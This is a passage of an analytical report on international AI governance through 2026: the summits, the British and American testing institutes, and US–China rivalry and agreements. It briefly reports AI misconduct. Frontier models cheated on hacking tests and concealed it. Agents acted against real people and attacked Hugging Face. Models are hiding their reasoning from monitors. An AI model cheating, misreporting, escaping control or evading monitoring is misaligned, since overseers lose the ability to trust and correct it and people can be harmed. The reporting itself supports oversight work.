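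President Macron called the Paris meeting an "AI Action Summit" and devoted much of it to investment. Sixty-one nations signed a declaration in favour of safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. US Vice President Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the United States refused to sign.

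Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government complained that the text was vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Critics suspected that Britain was simply following the United States, which the government denied. If its stated reasons were sincere, Britain wanted more about danger in the text, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had stopped caring about the risks. Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" because he thought it lacked urgency about powerful AI. Trade unions had used the same phrase about the Bletchley summit, but they wanted less attention to such dangers.

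New Delhi was the first of the summits held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It was much bigger than Bletchley, and much of it was about money. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments (NewsX, *What is Delhi AI Declaration*). Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 signatories and listed the declaration's themes, which include access to AI, economic growth, science, skills, and secure and trusted systems. Three more countries joined later, bringing the total to 91 countries and international organisations.

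The United States signed the New Delhi declaration this time, but Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The declaration's principles are voluntary (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*), so the United States could sign it and still hold that position.

Leading AI companies made promises in Delhi as well, agreeing to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. Both are worthwhile, particularly for countries whose languages the developers have neglected. But neither would stop a company from building a very dangerous model, whereas the companies that signed in Seoul had promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold.

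### Collapse or a change of subject?

People who think international cooperation on AI collapsed after Seoul can cite the missing thresholds, the American and British refusals to sign the Paris declaration, and the fact that the declarations stopped mentioning catastrophe. The summits have also become less frequent. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley, Paris about nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, sixteen months after New Delhi and eleven months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

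Switzerland has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for its 2027 AI summit in Geneva, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by the Swiss communications office BAKOM. The priorities are AI's benefits for prosperity and its safe and responsible use. The Swiss government also wanted a summit to draw attention to international law and fundamental rights. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN for ten years, is helping to shape the programme. The organisers have kept it open to new developments, so loss of control could return to the agenda, but they have not announced it as a main subject.

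The United Nations started a separate process in August 2025, when the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first meeting of the Dialogue was planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In September 2025 Bengio briefed the Security Council at a debate where Britain promoted its testing institute and the report he chairs (UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025)). That same week, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that nobody should permit. As of December 2026, governments had not done so.

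Bengio's project, now called the International AI Safety Report, has lasted better than anything else from Bletchley. His team finished an interim version for Seoul, a full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, about thirty countries nominated advisers, and Britain's testing institute provides the secretariat. The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments that disagree about regulation to support the same summary of the evidence, but the United States did not back the second edition. The report largely fulfils Schmidt and Suleyman's proposal, but it has not yet led governments to agree on rules.

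A change of subject describes the summits more accurately than a collapse of cooperation. About three times as many governments signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley, including the United States, which had not signed in Paris. Agreement was easier because the text required less of them. Someone who wants wider access to AI could fairly call this progress, but for someone who went to Bletchley worried about catastrophe, it is little different from a collapse.

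The hope for a standing process that would lead to binding commitments has **partly held**, because the meetings continue but have produced no binding commitments. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, but it came from outside the summits and is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The sceptics' forecast that the summits would produce only words has **held** for the declarations. It was wrong about the scientific report and the testing institutes, which also started at Bletchley and have survived.

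### What a testing institute does

A government that wants to know whether a new model is dangerous can rely on the developer's account or examine the model itself. Testing institutes exist to do the second. In Britain and the United States the procedure is roughly this:

1. The developer agrees to give the institute's staff access to a model, ideally before release.
2. The staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and look for ways round its safeguards.
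3. They report the results to the developer. They may also brief ministers and publish a summary.
4. The developer decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway.

If the result is bad, the British institute can urge the developer to wait, warn the government or go public. It can't forbid the release and, unlike the European Commission, it can't recall a model afterwards.

Better testing can't fully make up for a lack of authority over developers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that testers catch 80% of dangerous models and developers act on half of the warnings. The system then stops 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of dangerous releases. Perfect tests would raise that to 50%, while a legal duty to act on every warning would raise it to 80%.

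Companies sometimes act on an institute's advice without being forced to. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But the fixes took little work, and OpenAI wanted them as much as the testers did. There is no public case of an institute persuading a company to abandon a profitable model.

### Getting access

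The companies were slow to keep the promise they made at Bletchley. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given the British institute some access to its models before release, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. At that point, it would have seemed reasonable to predict that voluntary testing would fail.

Access improved within a few months. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had expected the world to handle AI badly. By December, the two institutes had jointly tested new models from both companies.

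The arrangement still depended on each company's goodwill. Google, the most cooperative developer in early 2024, shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after releasing it in March 2025. In July 2026, some testers told Axios they were getting far less time with models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Testing had become more expensive and the models' abilities harder to measure, while companies were rushing to launch.

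Even so, by 2026 the British institute had better access than most people expected in 2024. In April it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

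The minister spoke four days after the American export directive that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. A member of the Lords complained that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to cut off foreigners. Officials in Washington decided whether anyone in Britain could use the models, even though Britain's testers knew them unusually well.

### New names and narrower subjects

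On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the change as a turn towards defence and national security, and warned that government use of frontier models in those areas creates its own security risks.

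The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, dropping "safety" from its name. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was less worried about the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

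That was a fair reading in 2025. The administration had revoked Biden's order and could easily have closed an institute that Biden created, but it kept the testers and changed their priorities. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists the centre's work on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and its assessments of foreign models. The centre is also supposed to protect American companies from burdensome regulation by other governments, even though it looks for faults in those companies' products.

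The longer name dates from the autumn of 2026, after President Trump decided that the government should call AI "Super Intelligence". He announced the decision alongside a voluntary safety pact with the leading companies (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)).

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members share methods and research but are not obliged to act on each other's findings. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) describes how Britain uses both the network and bilateral agreements to spread its methods. A month after the Australian agreement, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on working together to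 make advanced AI safe, according to the AI Security Institute.

The British institute kept studying loss of control after Kyle removed "safety" from its name. Much of its most important work in 2026 was about models that deceive or escape the people monitoring them.

### What the British testers found

The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it wrote its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that AI was matching or overtaking human experts in a growing number of fields. The institute also reports that models anyone can download trailed the best closed models at hacking by six to ten months through most of 2025, but that the gap had narrowed to four to seven months for two Chinese models from 2026. The gap matters for any policy that restricts the leading models, because it suggests how soon similar abilities will be available to everyone.

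In July 2026 the institute reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated. Most did not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The institute then had an accident of its own during a hacking test, when agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task required. The institute published an incident report in August and suspended its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, and was able to resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The accident shows that skilled testers can also lose control of a model. The institute was more open about it than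 OpenAI was about its own incidents in the same period, since California's attorney general had to investigate OpenAI to learn how often it had lost control of its agents.

In May the institute's researchers predicted that AI systems would become harder to oversee unless someone intervened. In December the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent were already weakening, some faster than expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals.

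Together these findings support Oliver Habryka's forecast that nobody would ever develop tests that a deceptive AI could not fool. The forecast has no deadline, so it could still prove wrong, but it has held so far. In late 2026, one of the best testing bodies in the world reported that the problem was getting worse.

### Money, staff and authority

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the British institute's forerunner in June 2023, the ministry responsible for it employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. Many people doubted that a government could hire such specialists when companies paid several times as much. By September 2025, British ministers were telling the UN that their institute had more dedicated researchers than any comparable body in the world. The institute's access and published findings make this claim believable, though it is self-interested.

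The American centre has done much worse. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of starting. The next director resigned after a few months, and by November the centre still had no permanent head.

| | What supporters expected | British institute | American centre |
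|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Lasting public funding | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Staff | A strong technical team, despite low public pay | Large research staff | Very small; no permanent head in November 2026 |
| Access | Tests before each major release | Early access to leading models, by agreement | Early access, by agreement |
| Publication | Results that the public can use | Regular | Stopped by August 2026 |
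| Power to stop a release | A British law was promised in 2024 | None | None of its own |

The centre's website includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The June 2026 order gave the classified tests of hacking ability to the National Security Agency, leaving the centre with unclassified tests under voluntary agreements with companies.

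The centre's independence has shrunk too. Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to an office there. Critics fear that political appointees could soften results that embarrass the industry. Others could plausibly argue that being close to the president will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, since it had so little of either. But outsiders can't judge which is happening unless the centre publishes its results.

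Britain's failure was on legal power. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, and that November Kyle promised to make their voluntary testing agreements binding. The government's answers to members of parliament show how the plan faded:

- **March 2025:** Asked about regulatory powers for the institute, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government was clear in its ambition to legislate (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).
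- **July 2025:** Asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark said that existing regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).
- **December 2025:** A member of parliament called it "profoundly disappointing" that there would be no AI bill in that session (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025)).
- **April 2026:** Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute's role as building evidence for the government (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

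Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for hiring software or a medical chatbot, since each already has a regulator. But it doesn't cover a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use. Both the Hugging Face attack and the institute's own accident happened during tests.

The AI Security Institute has not publicly asked for more power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, it wrote that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. Yet it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to work with companies on good practice that might later inform formal standards. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. The institute depends on companies for access, so it has an obvious reason not to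 campaign for rules they dislike.

It is also part of a government ministry, and no law guarantees its independence. Members of parliament have had trouble supervising it. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting.

At the end of November the institute sent a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, and his office published it the next day (AI Security Institute (2026)). The letter caused alarm abroad. In *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, the Danish journalist Fischer-Nielsen (2026) reported that a new advance had sped up AI development and that the people behind it risked losing control. He added that Burnham, whose government had been more lenient towards AI than the rest of Europe, found the letter chilling.

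### Would more power help?

The forecast that governments could not build the skill to test frontier models has **failed** in Britain. It has **partly held** in the United States, where the centre found real flaws in 2025 but a year later lacked the money, leadership and publications of a serious testing body. The forecast that government action would be inadequate has **held** for both institutes' powers, since neither can stop a release or require a company to hand over a model.

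In September 2026 a coalition of American campaigners, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, told Senate leaders that voluntary openness goes "only as far as tech companies will allow". In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards that the government writes and enforces.

The best argument against giving a testing institute such powers is that companies might tell it less. Engineers will discuss a worrying result more freely with a colleague than with an official who can recall their product, and the British institute got early access to Mythos and Fable through a voluntary relationship. But a voluntary relationship also lets a company give testers less time, or none, whenever a launch is urgent. A government could also leave testing to the institute and give another body the power to act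 on the results.

The EU has done the opposite, giving its AI Office strong legal powers but few staff. If the office can get good information from OpenAI and Anthropic while threatening them with formal proceedings, the case for keeping cooperation with Britain's institute voluntary will look much weaker.

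## The United States and China

American officials who oppose binding AI rules often give China as the reason. Their argument depends on the forecasts that the two countries will race to build the most powerful AI whatever the danger, and that China would ignore safety, so American caution would only give away the lead.

### How two cautious developers can end up racing

Suppose two developers are building very powerful AI, and each can either take its time over safety or rush. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to the developer choosing the row.

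| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Rush | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both are careful. But a careful developer with a rushing rival gets nothing, so each one's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability *p*, then

value of being careful = 4*p*

value of rushing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Being careful is better only if *p* is above 2/3. Two developers who each put *p* at 60% will both rush and get 2 each, although both wanted 4.

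Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and reassurance can solve it. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each developer would rush even if it were certain that the other would be careful. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which the developers could escape only with an enforceable agreement. But if both thought a rushed AI would probably escape its maker's control, they would consider winning as bad as losing and have no reason to rush.

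In a 2013 model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to skimp on safety.

For the example to describe the United States and China, four things would have to be true:

- Each government can decide how fast its developers go, as if the country were a single player.
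- The countries are close enough that a delay for safety could change who comes first.
- Coming first brings a large and lasting advantage.
- Neither country can reliably check whether the other is being careful.

It is hard for the United States and China to check on each other's AI development, since neither can inspect the other's laboratories. But American companies mostly set their own pace, and they compete with each other at least as much as with China.

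### What people expected

The best-known forecast of an all-out race is *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after, and expected the US government to have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He warned that Chinese spies could easily steal AI companies' secrets. He wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead, because a lead of a few months would leave no time for safety.

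In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, China brings its leading developers together in mid-2026 and steals an American company's best model early in 2027. In one of the two endings, the Americans find signs that their AI is misaligned but carry on because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills everyone.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study AI risk at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of a race could create one. In the example above, each promise to win lowers the other side's estimate of *p*, until rushing is the sensible choice even for a side that would have preferred to be careful.

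Others thought China was too far behind to race. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and two other specialists on Chinese AI argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that the United States would not lose its lead by regulating AI, because Chinese language models were well behind and depended heavily on American research.

Forecasters also disagreed about export controls on AI chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the controls work, and that even if the Chinese chipmaker Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output. Chinese commentators mostly think more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure for much the same reason, though his company also wanted to sell chips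 to China.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people came to believe that China had nearly caught up with the United States in AI. OpenAI had first previewed a reasoning model four months earlier. DeepSeek had also said that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, but Nvidia still lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund, however, so R1 was a poor example of a state crash programme.

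The gap was still small in 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which an independent index ranked third, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) also compares the models on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Epoch AI separately found that the best models anyone can download had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, though Epoch AI's comparison also covers models from other countries.

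These figures probably understate the American lead, because they compare models that companies have released. Anthropic held Mythos back for months, and a laboratory's best model may be well ahead of anything on sale. Chinese developers also learn from American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. A developer that partly copies the leader can stay close without being able to overtake it, and will slow somewhat if the leader does.

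Some Chinese technology leaders doubt that China will soon catch up with the United States in AI, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a 20% or lower chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

### Chips and data centres

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It projects that this will rise to the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028, while the site's power capacity grows from 170 to 351 megawatts. Each megawatt would therefore provide less computing power than it does now.

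Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of about 200 to one. For 2028, it estimates 11 times as much memory and nine times as much computing per gigabyte, or about 100 to one. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

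The longer term is less certain. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing methods by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of that kind is not due until 2030. One contributor to the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if China masters the most advanced chipmaking machines and the United States runs short of electricity.

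American chip policy has changed direction several times:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocks sales of the best AI chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Also blocks the weaker versions that Nvidia made to fit the 2022 limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia made to fit the 2023 limits | Tighter |
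| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again, for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows sales of the stronger H200 to approved buyers, for a 25% cut | Looser |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that supply much computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, one of the weaker Nvidia chips that American companies could sell to China until the 2023 rule.

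The Council on Foreign Relations had made the opposite forecast, warning that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. But Chinese companies ordered few H200s during the brief loosening. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was because China was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

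Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented. Chinese chips have since begun to run popular models and to power some training, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

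The forecast that US export controls would slow China down has **held** so far for computing power. The forecast that they would spur Chinese chipmaking has **partly held**. Beijing now wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips even when better ones are legally available, and lifting the controls did not reverse that. But China made chip self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015, years before the controls, and its chip factories remain far behind.

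### No crash programme so far

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. There was no public sign of one by December 2026. Trump's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, gives researchers access to government computers and data so that they can use AI in science. Private investors and technology companies pay for nearly all frontier training.

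China's government spends heavily on chips, and in 2024 it set up a state fund of about $47 billion for the industry. Its main AI plan, published in August 2025, is an ambitious industrial policy focused on adoption rather than on reaching superintelligence quickly. The plan sets a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027.

A secret programme is possible, but one large enough to matter would need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. *AI 2027* predicted a merger of Chinese developers in 2026, which did not visibly happen, so that part of the scenario has **failed** on timing. Aschenbrenner's forecast of an American government project is **open** until the end of 2028. The view that China was too far behind to race has **failed** for models, where the two countries are only months apart, but it still describes chip production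 well.

### Would China ignore safety?

China regulated AI earlier than the United States did. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, its rules on deepfakes in January 2023 and its rules on generative AI in August 2023. One reader of Barnett's post used China to test whether governments regulate AI without being pushed by people worried about extinction. Those worries had little influence in Beijing, but China regulated AI anyway, which supports Barnett's claim that governments will regulate by default. However, the Chinese rules mostly address dangers other than extinction.

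China's 2023 rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, a company must test its model on at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. The first risk category listed in the standard is political and includes inciting people to overthrow the state. Passing these tests gives a company good evidence about whether its model will criticise the Communist Party, but little about whether it will help someone make a virus or hide its aims from its developers.

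Chinese officials have written about catastrophic risk too. In a 2019 white paper, the national committee for cybersecurity standards mentioned that autonomy might lead algorithms to improve themselves. In its 2023 draft of the chatbot standard, the committee told companies to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make biological weapons. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 covers loss of control, and the second version, released a year later, does so in more detail. China also signed the Bletchley declaration. But neither the declaration nor the framework is binding, and no Chinese law requires a developer to hold back a model that is dangerous in these ways.

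Chinese companies have made promises that resemble Western ones. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, promised to set up safety teams, try to elicit harmful behavior from their models before release, and study frontier risks. They did not name a level of risk at which they would stop. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Seoul commitments, did not publish a safety framework by the deadline of the Paris summit.

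Published safety tests are the best evidence of what companies do, but there are few of them. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that has surveyed Chinese safety work since 2023, found in 2025 that the number of papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year, but that only a few of the leading developers had published safety evaluations of their models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but didn't give detailed safety results until that September, when *Nature* published its paper. By contrast, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with risk thresholds with Concordia AI in July 2025, and the laboratory tested Chinese and American models against those thresholds.

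In September 2025, the American testing centre, CAISI, tested both countries' models with a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is supposed to help American companies compete, which is a reason for caution about the result, but anyone can download DeepSeek's model and repeat the test. Many of China's best models are also open, which adds to the safety problem because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

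China's counterpart to the testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in early 2025. It is a network of existing universities and laboratories that mainly represents China in discussions abroad. Unlike the British institute, it is not publicly known to routinely test leading models before release.

Beijing has been more active in diplomacy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, Asia Times reported. An organisation in Shanghai would increase China's influence whether or not it made AI safer, so the proposal is only weak evidence of concern about catastrophe.

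The forecast that China would ignore AI safety has **failed**. A forecast that China would do too little would have **held** so far, since Chinese policy on catastrophic risk consists mostly of statements and voluntary standards. American policy was much the same until California's law took effect in 2026, although the leading American companies publish far more about their tests than Chinese companies do.

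### What the two governments have agreed

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. Both sides sent mid-level officials and expected little, according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). The paper suggested that later talks cover human control of nuclear weapons.

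Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never said this before. China's summary of the meeting also affirmed the need for human control, according to Dawn. The agreement was easy in one respect, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It included no way to verify compliance.

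Talks on AI then lapsed until 2026. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China's summary named AI as an area for possible cooperation, but the two men announced nothing on it. In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* noted that the trade board created at the same summit left out AI and advanced chips.

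The most practical step came in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, when Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip controls out of that discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump and Xi accepted the idea in Washington within a week. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But the Chinese government's statement, otherwise almost identical to the American one, used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

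A channel like this could help in the way the stag hunt suggests. If a Chinese model accidentally attacked an American hospital, a quick warning might stop Washington from treating the attack as an act of war. But it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent expected the dialogue to also cover methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

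On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. The agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from planning a strike to pressing a button, and neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

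Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

None of these agreements limits how powerful a model either country may build. In September both leaders rejected calls from American technology companies to slow development, according to *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026). Xi has at least asked for more cooperation on safety, telling Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*). He repeated the appeal in Shenzhen, while Trump spoke against global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules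 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi's offer may still be sincere even though China is behind and has an obvious interest in coordinating with the leader. The United States could find out more by asking for something specific, such as shared results from tests for biological weapons.

### China as an argument against safeguards

American officials have used the race with China as a reason for weaker safeguards. Trump delayed and softened his order on frontier models because of it. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

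Companies have made the same argument. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws and cited DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was narrowing. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its commitment to pause, but it was referring to careless rivals in any country, including the United States.

The American lead of seven months, or about 30 weeks, makes competition with China a weak argument against modest precautions. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about two weeks each, and Anthropic's delay lasted at least six. An American company that stops for six weeks risks losing customers to another American company long before a Chinese one overtakes it. A federal rule that applied to all American companies would remove that risk and still leave most of the lead. Publishing a safety framework or paying an auditor takes even less time.

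The argument is much stronger against a long pause. If the United States alone halted for a year, it could lose its whole lead, although Chinese progress would slow somewhat without new American models to learn from, and chip shortages would still hold China back. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the country would have time to work on safety, but so far officials have more often tried to protect the lead than to use it for that.

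Competition with China has not prevented every restriction on American AI companies. US officials acted against Anthropic's two best models in June 2026 and then delayed GPT-5.6. They accepted that this would hurt American companies because they thought the models were dangerous enough to justify it.

The warning about rhetoric has **partly come true**. American leaders rejected rules by citing a race with China, although neither government was visibly running a crash programme. They still set up an alert channel with China. Private investment and rivalry among American companies would also have pushed development forward even without talk of a race with China.

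## What the warnings themselves caused

Officials in Washington have used fear of China to argue against AI rules. In 2023 several prominent AI researchers predicted that companies would use fear of human extinction to argue for rules that protected them from competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the companies it should control. People who worried about AI risk said governments had acted in 2023 partly because campaigners had spent years asking them to. If so, warnings that governments would neglect the risk helped prevent that neglect.

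### The accusation of capture

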